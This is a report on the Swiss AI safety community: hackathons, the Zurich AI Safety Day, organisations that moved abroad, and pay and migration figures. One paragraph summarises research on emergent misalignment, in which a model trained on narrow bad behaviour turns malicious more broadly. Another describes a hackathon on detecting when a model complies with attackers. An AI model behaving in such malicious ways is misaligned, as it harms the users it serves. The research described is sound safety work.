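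Promising teams had a chance to continue their projects through a fellowship run by Apart Research, the international organiser. AISIG, an AI safety group in the Netherlands, mentioned this fellowship and $2,000 in prizes when advertising what appears to be the same hackathon. *AI incident forecasting* took first place among more than 35 submissions, probably at this hackathon. The team fitted statistical models to a database of AI incidents and predicted 6 to 11 times as many incidents within five years. There is no sign that they worked in Lausanne, and no list of the EPFL projects or report of one continuing seems to be public.

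After a different Apart hackathon, AI Safety México published a list of its teams' projects and reported that one, on regulation in a middle power, had won a place in the fellowship. Almost none of the Mexican participants had done AI safety research before, so a group of beginners can produce work worth continuing.

Most hackathon participants probably don't submit a report. By November 2025, Apart Research (2025) had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports across 45 hackathons. If the average team had four members, about 1,940 people, or 39%, worked on a submitted report. The others may have dropped out during the weekend or signed up without starting.

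Lausanne AI Alignment, which seems to have been SAIL's forerunner, had organised at least two hackathons at EPFL before the forecasting weekend. One was about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *AI safety Hackathon*, the group promised starter templates so that participants could spend the 48 hours on research. Another was about failures that arise when several AI systems interact. According to the group's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, teams with a suitable demonstration could become co-authors of a large report with the Cooperative AI Foundation. Apart Research says that the report used results from the hackathon, but it is unclear whether any came from Lausanne.

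SAIL's next hackathon, on 9 and 10 May 2026, was more specialised. Teams of five were to study five coding models and examine what happens inside a model when it complies with an attacker's request. In one track, they would train probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect harmful compliance before the model has written its answer. In the other, they would work out which parts of the input made the model comply. Participants had to be fluent in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. SAIL's *Hack your way into LLMs* offered prizes of CHF 1,000, 500 and 300, along with "a real shot at a publishable result in 48 hours".

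That was optimistic for a weekend, but SAIL ran the event with the MLO Lab, a machine learning laboratory at EPFL. A team with a promising result would have had researchers nearby who could help turn it into a paper. Forecasting teams that wanted to continue had to compete for a place in an international fellowship. No paper from the May hackathon seems to have appeared yet.

### The Zurich AI Safety Day

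The largest event of 2025 was a ten-hour conference at ETH Zurich on Saturday 27 September, attended by more than 200 people from across Europe. BlueDot Impact and Zurich AI Safety hosted it, and Open Philanthropy funded it. The idea came from a BlueDot Impact discussion group. The volunteers who organised the conference had experience in AI safety field-building but little with conferences, and the event was bigger than they had thought possible in Zurich. Their account of it doesn't include the budget.

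They wanted to bring senior professionals and motivated newcomers into the field, connect people already working on AI safety in Switzerland and Europe, and make it easier to recruit in Zurich afterwards. The city was a good place to try this because it has ETH and large technology companies, including Google DeepMind.

The volunteers first approached a few organisations they already knew, and each acceptance made the next one easier to get. Before the event, BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* advertised more than 15 organisations, describing them as hiring and looking for collaborators. More than 20 came, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research, all from outside Switzerland.

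More than 350 people applied. The organisers wanted 60% of participants to have experience in AI safety and 40% to be new to it. Newcomers, who included professional researchers from other fields, made up 36.5% of those who came. Participants were at very different career stages, and the largest group, early-career professionals, made up only about a quarter of the total.

There were 14 talks and workshops, with separate afternoon tracks for technical research, governance and careers. The technical topics included interpretability and scalable oversight, and the governance topics included controls on computing power and international policy. Over lunch, participants could ask about jobs at the organisations' booths in the exhibition hall. The organisers invited the speakers to a brunch on Sunday morning, when most of the organisations' representatives were still in town and could talk to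 each other without students waiting to speak to them.

### What went wrong

Most of the problems came from starting late. Funding was confirmed only a month before the conference, and the organisers later admitted they had been a little impatient because AI seemed to be advancing so fast. They had arranged rooms early through the student organisation at ETH, but could not settle all the details with the university until they had the grant. Other student groups could book rooms the same way, and one had an event in the building that day. Some participants got lost, and the venue's staff had less time for the conference.

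The organisers also ran out of time to set up the conference app properly and never showed participants some of its networking features, which made it harder for them to find the people they most wanted to meet. This was probably the most serious mistake, because participants most often named one-to-one conversations as one of the most valuable parts of the day.

Other mistakes were minor. The organisers printed the schedule a week early and handed it out even though it had changed, which caused more confusion than having no printed schedule would have. Sessions had different lengths, so the organisers could not easily fill the gap with another session when a speaker dropped out. They also recommend that first-time organisers keep up to 20% of the budget in reserve. They had such a reserve only because the venue cost less than expected.

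The organisers also invited journalists and politicians to discuss the risks of AI, but none took part. Involving them was not a main aim, and the organisers were unsure whether another approach would have worked better. A month's notice may have been too short for politicians. The panel in Lausanne had attracted the president of the Science Council, perhaps because she already had reason to care about the national programme it discussed.

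### How successful was it?

The organisers received 85 responses to their feedback form, a 34% response rate, so they must have asked about 250 people. The average rating was 4.63 out of 5. The table converts the other main results into numbers of people. The last column is a lower limit, because it assumes nobody who ignored the form would have given the same answer.

| Answer | Share of respondents | People | Share of all 250, at least |
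|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on concrete next steps | 80% | 68 | 27% |
| Found the day at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done | 74% | 63 | 25% |
| Named one-to-one conversations among the most valuable parts | 67% | 57 | 23% |
| Named informal contacts | 58% | 49 | 20% |
| Named the organisations' booths | 50% | About 43 | 17% |

The true figure is probably between the two percentages. People who were bored and left early are less likely to fill in a form, but many people who enjoy a conference don't fill one in either. If the other 165 were half as likely as the respondents to have decided on next steps, the total would be 134 people, or 54%.

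Santos and colleagues, advertising the next conference in July 2026, wrote that 80% of participants had left with concrete next steps, but the evidence supports this only for respondents. They also repeated that the event had been named the best of more than 230 at Swiss AI Weeks, without mentioning that the award came from a local performance art group.

The comparison with other uses of time is hard to interpret, because three times as valuable may not be a high bar for somebody who would have spent the Saturday at home. The organisations' representatives go to many such events, so their views are more informative. Some rated the day between an EAGx (a regional effective altruism conference) and an EA Global (one of the movement's main conferences), and a few rated it above an EA Global. The organisers did not say how many representatives they asked.

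Participants also reported making about five new meaningful connections each. CHERI's fellows expected to stay in touch with around five people after a whole summer, but the two figures measure different things. A good conversation at a booth may count as a meaningful connection even if the two people never contact each other again.

Deciding on a next step is also much easier than getting a job. One participant was glad to have met possible PhD supervisors, but still had to apply, win a place and finish the degree before becoming a researcher in the field. The organisers included goal-setting and reflection exercises in the opening and closing sessions. These exercises are sensible, but people who have just done one will naturally say that they have a next step, which could be as small as reading a paper.

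If all 68 people had decided to apply for a research fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants, about two would have got in. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since most participants already had experience in AI safety and nobody needs a selection committee's approval to start a collaboration. Still, 68 intentions might produce few placements. Some of those placements would also have happened without the conference. Lena, the ETH student with a PhD already arranged, would have been one of the 68 if she had gone and resolved to email a future colleague.

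The organisers do not seem to have published a follow-up survey. In July 2026, almost ten months after the conference, Santos and colleagues were still quoting the original feedback and mentioned no resulting jobs, PhD places or collaborations. A follow-up would have taken little effort, because the organisers already had everyone's contact details. They could also have asked the applicants who did not attend, perhaps 100 or more, what they had done since. Those applicants may have been less promising, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would give some idea of how much difference the day made.

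### The Swiss AI Safety Days 2026

The organisers planned a longer event for the following year, the Swiss AI Safety Days, at ETH on 7 and 8 November 2026. Santos and colleagues announced it on 16 July and invited people to sign up to hear when registration would open. They promised more organisers and more time to prepare, which would address the main problem of 2025. They also planned more networking and career conversations and added field-building to the topics.

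The targets were more than 300 participants and more than 30 organisations. Reaching 300 would be an increase of about half over the "200+" participants in the announcement, but only about a fifth over the roughly 250 that the feedback figures imply. The second day may matter more, because if 300 people came on both days, they would spend more than twice as much time at the conference in total as the 2025 participants did, and would have more chance to follow up a first conversation.

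The dates have passed, but there seem to be no public figures for attendance, organisations or feedback. The figures of 300 and 30 are only what the organisers hoped for in July.

### Why hold a conference on AI alone?

One of the organisers, MariusWenk, is a community builder at EA Switzerland. He wanted a conference without effective altruism in its name because, he argues in *How cause-area specific conferences can strengthen the EA community*, AI safety has grown so much that it risks taking over effective altruism's own events. Many local groups talk about it more and more, and 80,000 Hours has made it the focus of its work. This makes it harder to discuss other causes, or the principles of effective altruism, at local meetings.

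The Centre for Effective Altruism has responded by putting the principles of effective altruism first in its community building. Wenk supports this but points out that it means less help for AI safety, which therefore needs its own events. He thinks these would also attract people who don't want to identify with effective altruism, and people curious about AI who happen to see a conference on a local events site. Participants at an AI safety conference may also come to see themselves as members of that field, rather than of effective altruism as they might at an EAGx.

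Finally, he argues that a large AI event could attract people from AI companies, universities and politics who would be useful contacts even if they never worked on safety. The Zurich conference partly supports this, since it drew professional researchers from outside the field but no politicians.

Wenk wants the AI safety and effective altruism communities to stay connected, so he would keep the general conferences and add the specialised ones. He thinks people in AI safety benefit from understanding effective altruism's reasons for doing good, and that many people in effective altruism might do the most good by working on AI. His proposal partly answers EA Switzerland's worry that people who come only for AI will stop questioning their own projects, but some of them will skip the general conferences.

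It also means more work, and a conference for hundreds of people takes time that EA Switzerland's two organisers could spend on the general programme. The Zurich conference still relied on the movement despite its new label. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team provided planning materials and helped with the app.

A reader of Wenk's post agreed that effective altruism conferences should cover many causes, and found it "absolutely wild" that AI safety had no large recurring conference. The reader offered the web address aisafety.global to anyone who wanted to start one. Wenk replied that the Zurich event was not yet recurring, but the address might be useful for later events.

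In another discussion, MariusWenk suggested a way for AI safety groups in different countries to keep in touch between conferences. A national organisation could start with monthly calls to its neighbours, invite more groups as the calls became known, and eventually hand over to a separate network with its own name and coordinator. He thought this would be easier than founding an international body from scratch.

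The case for a separate conference depends mainly on whether it reaches people an effective altruism conference would miss. About 91 of the 250 participants in Zurich were new to AI safety, which is encouraging, but some of them may have heard about the conference through an effective altruism group. The organisers could have asked participants whether they had ever attended an effective altruism event, but they published no figure for this.

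## Organisations that grew out of the Swiss groups, and where they went

Switzerland has produced several AI safety organisations. The two that train researchers, Pivotal Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, now do so in London. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with diplomats, stayed in Geneva.

### CHERI becomes Pivotal Research

In spring 2024 CHERI changed its name and leadership and moved its fellowship to London. The old name no longer fitted because the organisation now had projects outside Switzerland. Naomi Nederlof stepped down as director and became an adviser. The new co-directors were Tobias Häberli, previously CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker, who had been a research manager for technical AI safety at ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that had competed with CHERI the summer before.

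The first London programme lasted nine weeks, one more than in Geneva. Fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also housed BlueDot Impact, Apollo Research and the MATS extension programme. They received £5,000, help with travel and accommodation, and lunch and dinner on weekdays.

When a reader asked about the move, Pivotal Research replied that the main reason was Switzerland's "comparatively small GCR network". Only the fellowship was moving. Mentoring was mostly online, so London's main advantage was the other people in the office. At LISA, fellows could have lunch with people who might later hire them, while in Geneva they had each other and some visiting speakers.

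The organisers had also concluded that fellowships alone are a poor way to create a hub, because they are seasonal and can't keep people for long. Suppose 16 fellows arrive in Geneva in July. By the end of August they know one another and have some research to show, but the programme has no jobs to offer them, so those who want to continue apply to organisations elsewhere. Most of them have left by the time a new group arrives the next July, and the organisers have to rebuild the network almost from nothing.

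This is plausible, but it is based on three summers, and Pivotal gave no figures for how many fellows stayed in Switzerland. CHERI had hardly tested the idea. Its 2022 fellows worked mostly apart, so 2023 may have been the only year when all the fellows lived in one Swiss city for the whole programme. CHERI also doesn't seem to have tried paying fellows to stay on, which Pivotal later did in London.

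The reader who had asked about the move argued that another fellowship would stand out less in London and Cambridge, which already had MATS and ERA, and that mainland Europe had fewer programmes of this kind. Pivotal largely agreed.

The objection matters more if the British programmes compete for the same few people, since a place at Pivotal adds little to the career of someone who would otherwise have gone to ERA. However, these programmes reject so many applicants that a new one in London could easily fill its places with capable people the others had turned down. The objection is stronger for students in Switzerland, such as the newcomers CHERI had found through university newsletters, who might join a local programme but never think of one abroad. The London fellowship was open to them, but they now had to compete with applicants from all over the world for a summer in another country.

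In the same reply, Pivotal said it saw value in spreading programmes geographically and was considering future projects outside the established hubs. The programmes it has advertised since then all seem to have been in London.

### Pivotal after 2024

Until 2025 the fellowship ran only in summer. That year, one cohort began in February, as Pivotal Research (2024) had announced, and a second began at the end of June. By 2026 a cohort had about 25 fellows, and the stipend had risen to between £6,000 and £8,000. Pivotal also raised its reward for recommending a successful candidate from $100 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2026.

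The extensions were probably the most important change. Fellows with strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and office space, so someone who began in February 2026 could have stayed at LISA until October. In November 2025, about 70% of recent fellows were on an extension, according to Pivotal Research (2025). By April 2026, Pivotal Research called the extensions a substantial part of what the fellowship offers and put their acceptance rate in the last cohort at about 90%.

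This partly solves the problem the organisers had described in Geneva. CHERI's last programme ran for eight weeks in 2023. In 2026 Pivotal's programmes covered about 23 weeks, including a separate nine-week fellowship on defence against biological threats from August to October, and the extensions filled much of the rest of the year. A Swiss programme with the same money might also have kept more people, at least for a few months, but they would still have had to find jobs afterwards, and there were few nearby.

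Pivotal Research has announced that its next AI safety programme will be longer again, with 15 weeks of funded, full-time research in London from 18 January 2027. That is nearly twice as long as the Geneva summer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) starts a three-month fellowship in London on the same day, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, so nobody can do both. For people interested in governance, the objection about similar programmes still applies. But GovAI has also supplied Pivotal with mentors, and organisations in a hub often both compete and work together.

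### From Basel to London, by way of Berlin

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) left Switzerland much earlier. It works on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), mainly those that advanced AI systems might cause, for example by fighting or threatening one another. Volunteers founded it in July 2013, two years before EA Geneva began. It had no expenses in 2013 and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020.

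CLR comes from a different branch of the Swiss movement than CHERI does. In 2015 two Basel associations carried out that branch's work: GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of a German organisation, and an earlier Effective Altruism Switzerland. The Effective Altruism Foundation took over from both. The branch also had student groups, and for 2014 the Foundation recorded 20 talks and meetups by a group at the University of Basel and nine by one at the University of St. Gallen. CLR did not grow out of today's EA Switzerland, because neither of the city groups that formed EA Switzerland existed yet.

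The Effective Altruism Foundation opened a new headquarters in Berlin in 2016 and grew that year from 13 full-time employees to more than 25, according to its *Our plans for 2017*. It doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it left Basel. At the time it was running conferences and lecture tours and giving donation advice across the German-speaking countries, and Berlin was a sensible base for that work. It had already held two conferences there that year, each with at least 250 participants. Its legal seat remained in Basel.

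The reasons for the second move are much clearer. By 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation had handed its community building over to others and become a small research group concerned with AI. That year it moved its team of six from Berlin to London. It said the move would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and would allow it to work with researchers in London and Oxford. Its study of unusually successful research groups had also persuaded it that its researchers should sit closer together.

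When it moved to London, the foundation lost access to free office space and faced a much higher cost of living than in Berlin. Its budget for 2020 was $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, or about $134,000 each. The foundation probably did value being near other researchers, since it gave up a free office to move closer to them. Some supporters disagreed with the decision and had the impression that nobody had thought it through. The foundation later admitted that it had explained the move carelessly.

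In March 2020 the research group took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). One reason was that people could easily confuse the Effective Altruism Foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially now that both were in Britain (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024 and ceased operations in 2025. Its German sister association is also inactive, according to EAF Germany.

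The foundation's most visible legacy in Switzerland is an increase in Zurich's aid to poor countries, which is unrelated to AI. In 2016 it launched a ballot initiative on the city's aid, and in 2019 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. AI research groups don't depend on Swiss voters as this campaign did, so they can work in any city where their staff want to live.

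The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is still small, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its executive director left in January 2025 and a new research director left in August. CLR nevertheless contributed to the original research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in other ways too. It also led work on inoculation prompting, a way to limit this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave badly only when told to.

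CLR accepted only four people to its 2025 summer fellowship, despite a record number of applications, and then hired one of them, Daniel Tan. CHERI also ran a summer fellowship, but it had no research team for a successful fellow to join in September. Even a summer fellowship can therefore help to build a hub if an employer runs it.

### PIBBSS, a Swiss project only on paper

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the interdisciplinary fellowship that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for through EA Switzerland in 2021. Its fellows came from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. The idea was that people who study intelligence in nature or society might notice things about AI that computer scientists miss.

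The first programme ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. It had two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague, and fellows could work from a shared office in Prague. The organisers mention no Swiss venue in their account. Each fellow received $3,000 a month, so stipends for three months would have come to $180,000, or 59% of the $305,000 grant. Fellows could spend that money wherever they lived.

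The organisers thought the programme had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, many of whom had known little about AI risk before. Some changed their research direction or found new jobs. The organisers saw no sign that fellows would drift away from AI safety, as their funder had feared, but said it was too early to know. Very little of this benefit went to the community in Switzerland, where PIBBSS had no office or staff.

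It is unclear where PIBBSS is now based. Its fellowship doesn't appear to have been in Switzerland in the first place, so it would be wrong to describe PIBBSS as a Swiss organisation that moved away.

### Why the Simon Institute stayed in Geneva

The Simon Institute is the organisation still in Switzerland with the closest connection to the Swiss groups. Its founders, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, met as international relations students in 2014 and started EA Geneva the following year. Seifert left university in 2016 to make the group more professional. For three years, he and Stauffer led an EA Geneva working group on understanding and improving policymaking, and in March 2021 they turned it into a separate institute.

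EA Geneva continued to help the institute by accepting donations on its behalf until the institute had its own charitable status, and by screening people who wanted advice on policy careers. Seifert sits on the board of EA Switzerland, which he helped to build into an organisation with an annual budget of about half a million francs, according to the European Leadership Network's *Konrad Seifert*.

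In their launch announcement, Seifert and Stauffer gave several reasons for choosing Geneva. Most international organisations are there, and almost every government has a diplomatic mission, so an idea that catches on in Geneva can reach many capitals. They estimated that policy events bring more people to the city each year than the about 300,000 who live there. Geneva's foundations also held $17 billion, most of it nearly impossible to obtain from outside. The founders had lived there since 2014 and already knew many of the people they wanted to influence. They considered Brussels only as a place where they might support a similar project later.

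The announcement calls for some caution because it was also an appeal for between $113,000 and $2 million, which gave the founders good reason to make their home town sound ideal. They may simply have preferred to stay. But the institute has remained in Geneva for more than five years, outlasting the two-year trial the founders set themselves, after which their board was to decide whether they had succeeded.

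In that time the institute has narrowed its focus from global catastrophic risks in general to AI, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. One of its first projects was an exercise on pandemic preparedness for people who work on the Biological Weapons Convention. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes its current work as frontier AI diplomacy, which includes research on international rules and teaching diplomats about AI. The institute did not have to move to make this change, because the same diplomats deal with both pandemics and AI.

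CHERI's fellows had some of the same advantages in Geneva in 2023, but most were early in their careers and needed to meet future employers and colleagues in AI safety. The Simon Institute needed access to governments, which is available in Geneva all year. Its founders were also settled in the city, while CHERI's fellows came for eight weeks.

### EuroSafeAI, a possible new employer

EuroSafeAI is a non-profit research organisation led by Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. It studies what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, for example in markets or supply chains, as well as threats to democracy and the misuse of language models. According to Jinesis Lab's *EuroSafeAI Launch Event*, 72 people attended the launch in Zurich, where Jin and four others gave short talks. About as many people attended Safe AI Lausanne's panel in 2024.

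The organisation is an association with its seat in Uetikon am See, on Lake Zurich. Two of its three board members live in the canton of Zurich. OnlineInfo.ch's *EuroSafeAI* (2026), which reproduces the commercial register, lists them as Xuanqiang Huang of Zurich, the president, and Pepijn Cobben of Uetikon, the vice-president. Huang is presumably the Angelo Huang who spoke at the launch. The third board member, Jin, leads the organisation and lives in Tübingen, Germany, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Jin Zhijing* (2026).

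It isn't yet clear how many people EuroSafeAI will employ in Switzerland. Its board members are unpaid, which is common in Swiss associations and doesn't prevent it from paying researchers. EuroSafeAI says on its website that it is looking for "talented researchers and professionals", but doesn't give the number of posts, the salaries or the place of work. The University of Toronto hosts the site. EuroSafeAI's listed collaborators include ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the UK's AI Security Institute, so some of the research could easily happen abroad.

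There is also no evidence that EuroSafeAI grew out of the community groups. Neither its website nor the launch announcement mentions Zurich AI Safety or EA Switzerland, and its visible connections are with universities. Some of its researchers may have attended local events, but it seems to have started in Jin's academic network. The groups could still benefit from it, since a student who finishes the Zurich course could apply there without leaving the region if it offers a paid post.

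### Origins and present seats

| Organisation | Origin | Present seat | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Research | CHERI, a project of EA Switzerland | Fellowship in London since 2024; the rest of the organisation did not move that year | Small Swiss network; more colleagues in London |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | Two associations in Basel | In liquidation, with its legal seat in Basel; main office moved to Berlin in 2016 and London in 2019 | None found for Berlin; staff and collaboration for London |
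| Center on Long-Term Risk | Volunteers in 2013, then a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation | London | Easier to attract and keep staff; researchers in London and Oxford |
| PIBBSS | Research fellowship funded through EA Switzerland | Unclear; 2022 events near Oxford and Prague | None found |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Working group of EA Geneva | Geneva | United Nations, diplomatic missions, local foundations and the founders' own contacts |
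| EuroSafeAI | Apparently Zhijing Jin's academic network | Uetikon am See, canton of Zurich | None found |

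## Why the Swiss community stayed small

### Small compared with what?

EA Switzerland has about 200 active members. Switzerland has 9.1 million inhabitants, according to Facts Day's *One third of the Swiss population was born abroad*, so about one in 45,000 is an active member. Effective altruism is a small movement everywhere, and the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people in the movement, allows a rough comparison with other countries.

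Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2018 Series* reports more respondents from Switzerland than from the Netherlands, Sweden or Norway. The Netherlands had twice as many inhabitants, so the Swiss rate per head was more than double the Dutch rate. It was also at least a fifth higher than the Swedish rate. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* lists Switzerland among the top five countries for respondents per head, along with New Zealand, Norway, Australia and the UK. Germany had far more respondents than Switzerland but was not in the top five.

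These rankings depend on very few people. Sweden's 1.4% of respondents in 2019 was about 28 people, so Switzerland could have ranked above it per head with 24. In a small country, an organiser who persuades a dozen more members to take the survey can change its rank. A reader of OscarD's *Number of EAs per capita by country* (2024) also found that GDP per head predicts most of the differences between countries, so a country as rich as Switzerland should rank high.

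The Netherlands has since overtaken Switzerland in absolute numbers. In 2024 it had 5.8% of respondents, the fourth-largest share in the world. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the sample size as roughly 1,850, so about 107 respondents lived in the Netherlands, or six per million inhabitants. Switzerland had fewer respondents, and would have needed about 54 to match the Dutch rate but only 14 to match Germany's, so it is probably still well ahead of Germany per head.

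Attendance at that year's EA Global conference in London followed a similar pattern. Germany had 95 attendees and the Netherlands 61, according to a reader of OscarD's post, and Switzerland had fewer than either. Switzerland would have matched the Dutch per-capita rate with 31 attendees.

The Swiss community is small in absolute numbers but probably not for the size of the country. Absolute numbers still matter for hiring, because an organisation that needs three interpretability researchers has to find all three, however small the country is. London alone had about 124 respondents in 2024, more than all of Switzerland.

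All these figures count effective altruists, not people who work on AI safety. The two groups overlap, since Swiss respondents in 2018 were more likely to choose AI risk than global poverty as their top cause. But nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety researchers in Switzerland or yearly membership figures for EA Switzerland, so it is easier to show that the community is small than that it has stayed the same size.

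### Too few safety jobs

If a shortage of employers and mentors holds the community back, we would expect people to become interested, get some training, and then go abroad or take other work. Pivotal Research said it moved its fellowship to London mainly because Switzerland's network was small. EA Switzerland says a lack of local projects makes it hard to persuade people to leave less useful jobs.

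Switzerland has plenty of AI employers. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic among the American companies with offices in Zurich. Some of these companies have safety teams, but their Zurich offices do not necessarily offer safety jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* was an advert for a job helping to build the company's next language models, mainly by improving how they handle images and other media. That work makes models more capable, and some people in AI safety would rather nobody did it. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL*, a September 2026 advert, was for a role closer to safety, on the team that protects the company's AI systems.

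Even engineers at these offices who build models could supervise a student project or speak at a paper discussion. If they did, the shortage of mentors would ease sooner than the shortage of jobs.

The Netherlands isn't a major centre of AI safety employment either, yet its effective altruism community seems to have grown faster than Switzerland's. So a lack of jobs probably limits the number of professionals more than the number of people who come to meetings.

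### What a graduate gives up

EA Switzerland calls companies such as Google, Meta and IBM "a very powerful magnet" for well-trained engineers. If pay is the reason, these companies should pay much more than AI safety organisations, and most graduates who could work at either should choose the companies.

Jonas, a classmate of Lena's, is about to finish his master's degree at ETH and can either join Google in Zurich or apply to run Zurich AI Safety. *Google*, an anonymous post on the programming site LeetCode, describes an offer to a new graduate in Zurich of CHF 128,000 in salary, a 15% bonus and $70,000 in shares over four years. The total is about CHF 161,500 a year at the exchange rate implied by the user's own total. The post is undated and describes only one offer, but the amount is plausible. Fortune (2023) gave a range of CHF 153,000 to 225,000 for a typical software engineer at Google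 in Zurich, based on data from the salary website Glassdoor.

The director's job at Zurich AI Safety paid CHF 75,000, about a quarter less than the average starting salary for ETH master's graduates. AcademicJobs, citing the ETH Career Centre, puts that average at about CHF 102,000.

The table assumes that taxes and compulsory contributions take 30% of the highest salary, 23% of the middle one and 20% of the lowest, and that living in Zurich costs CHF 48,000 a year.

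| Job | Pay before deductions | Pay after deductions | Left after living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New graduate at Google in Zurich | CHF 161,500 | CHF 113,000 | CHF 65,000 |
| Average ETH master's graduate | CHF 102,000 | CHF 78,500 | CHF 30,500 |
| Director of Zurich AI Safety | CHF 75,000 | CHF 60,000 | CHF 12,000 |

Google pays a little over twice as much, but Jonas could save more than five times as much there because his rent would be the same in either job. If he lived more cheaply, on CHF 36,000 a year, he could still save about three times as much at Google.

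A research fellowship is a bigger sacrifice in the short term. Pivotal pays at most £8,000 for nine weeks, or roughly CHF 8,500, while Google would pay about CHF 28,000 for the same period. Living costs in Zurich would use up nearly the whole stipend, and Jonas would have to find a job afterwards.

The gap is wider for experienced people, whom the field needs most. The pre-training job at Anthropic pays between CHF 280,000 and 680,000, according to Talanto and IamExpat's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026). Even the lower figure is almost four times the salary at Zurich AI Safety.

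There is less evidence on what graduates choose. In ICTjournal's *Les géants américains de la tech à l'assaut des talents suisses* (2026), Andreas Krause, head of the ETH AI Center, says a large share of the centre's graduates join big technology companies. Pascal Kaufmann, a founding member of the network ETH Circle, says it is extremely hard to recruit someone when an American company thirty metres away offers several times the salary. Kaufmann was talking about Swiss AI companies, and recruiting would usually be even harder for a nonprofit. But neither knows how many of these graduates considered AI safety.

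High pay also can't be the whole explanation. The San Francisco Bay Area has at least as many highly paid technology jobs as Zurich, but 9% of respondents to the 2019 survey lived there, a large share even for an area that size. People there can also find AI safety jobs without moving. In Zurich, Jonas has to compare a job at Google with a 14-month contract, an unpaid role or a move to London. High salaries probably hold a community back most where there are few good AI safety jobs nearby. They also attract people to Switzerland, some of whom later join the community.

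### The cost of running projects

EA Switzerland argues that high living costs make local projects expensive and mean that its members need higher salaries to work remotely for organisations abroad. If these costs were a major obstacle, projects would probably move to cheaper places.

The projects that left mostly accepted higher costs. The Effective Altruism Foundation moved from Berlin to London even though London was more expensive. CHERI also moved to London, and its funding per fellow appears to have risen. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants for the Geneva programme came to about $18,000 per fellow, based on an estimated 16 fellows, while its 2024 grant for London came to about $26,000 for each of 15 fellows. The grants may have covered different things, but there is no sign that the fellowship left to save money.

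High costs may still prevent projects from starting, which grant records would not show. They could also deter remote employers. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences' *Careers after bachelor's degree Computer Science* gives a median starting salary of around CHF 90,000 and a median of CHF 122,000 for engineers of all ages. An organisation that pays all its remote staff the same would have to offer roughly that much to compete in Zurich, and could hire more people elsewhere for the same money. There seem to be no figures on how many EA Switzerland members have lost or turned down remote jobs because of salary.

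### Do people stay or leave?

EA Switzerland believes that people who settle in Switzerland rarely leave, mainly because they are financially secure and live well. Someone who won't move to London for an AI safety job and can't find one in Zurich is likely to stay at a bank or technology company.

It supports this with the 2022 EA Survey, in which almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as were born there. In 2024, 62% of respondents in Switzerland came from another country, compared with about a third of the general population. These figures show that many people arrive, but they don't show that few leave. A German who studies at ETH, joins the local group and then moves to London will appear in the survey as a German living in Britain and won't be counted in the Swiss figures.

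A Federal Statistical Office survey is better evidence. It found that 63% of foreign residents wanted to stay in Switzerland for good, as de Boer reports in *Vast majority of expats want to stay in Switzerland forever, poll finds*. However, people who want to stay may still leave. The survey also covered foreign residents in general, many of whom have families and long-standing jobs, so foreign master's students may feel differently.

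The October 2026 reports on recruitment seem to contradict EA Switzerland, but the "brain drain" they describe includes graduates who never leave Zurich. Netzwoche and ICTjournal both summarise an article in the Zurich newspaper NZZ about AI graduates from ETH and EPFL joining American companies. The NZZ calls this a brain drain because foreign companies benefit from the graduates' skills. Netzwoche's introduction says that many of them do not stay in Switzerland, but both summaries explain that graduates join these companies either in the United States or in their Swiss offices. Google alone had more than 5,000 workers in Zurich by 2023, according to Fortune.

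For example, suppose that 60 out of 100 graduates join American companies, 45 of them in Zurich and 15 in California. A newspaper could say that Swiss companies lost all 60, while a migration survey would count only the 15 who left Switzerland. These numbers are invented, and the NZZ found no exact figures for how many graduates join the big companies.

The two claims probably also describe people at different stages of life. A foreign student with no permanent job can move easily, but ten years later the same person may have a well-paid job in Zurich and children at school there. The groups at ETH and EPFL recruit many students, so they may lose people to jobs abroad. EA Switzerland's members are mainly professionals, who may stay in the country but not change careers.

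Some data support student turnover as an explanation. At least a third of Swiss respondents in 2024 were students, one of the highest shares of any country, which helps to explain why local groups keep having to find new organisers. But when Dullaghan compared cities relative to population, university towns such as St Andrews, Oxford and Cambridge ranked highest, even though their students leave too. Turnover makes a group fragile but doesn't necessarily keep it small. Zurich AI Safety's decision to hire a director should show how much difference continuity makes.

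### Caution about career risk

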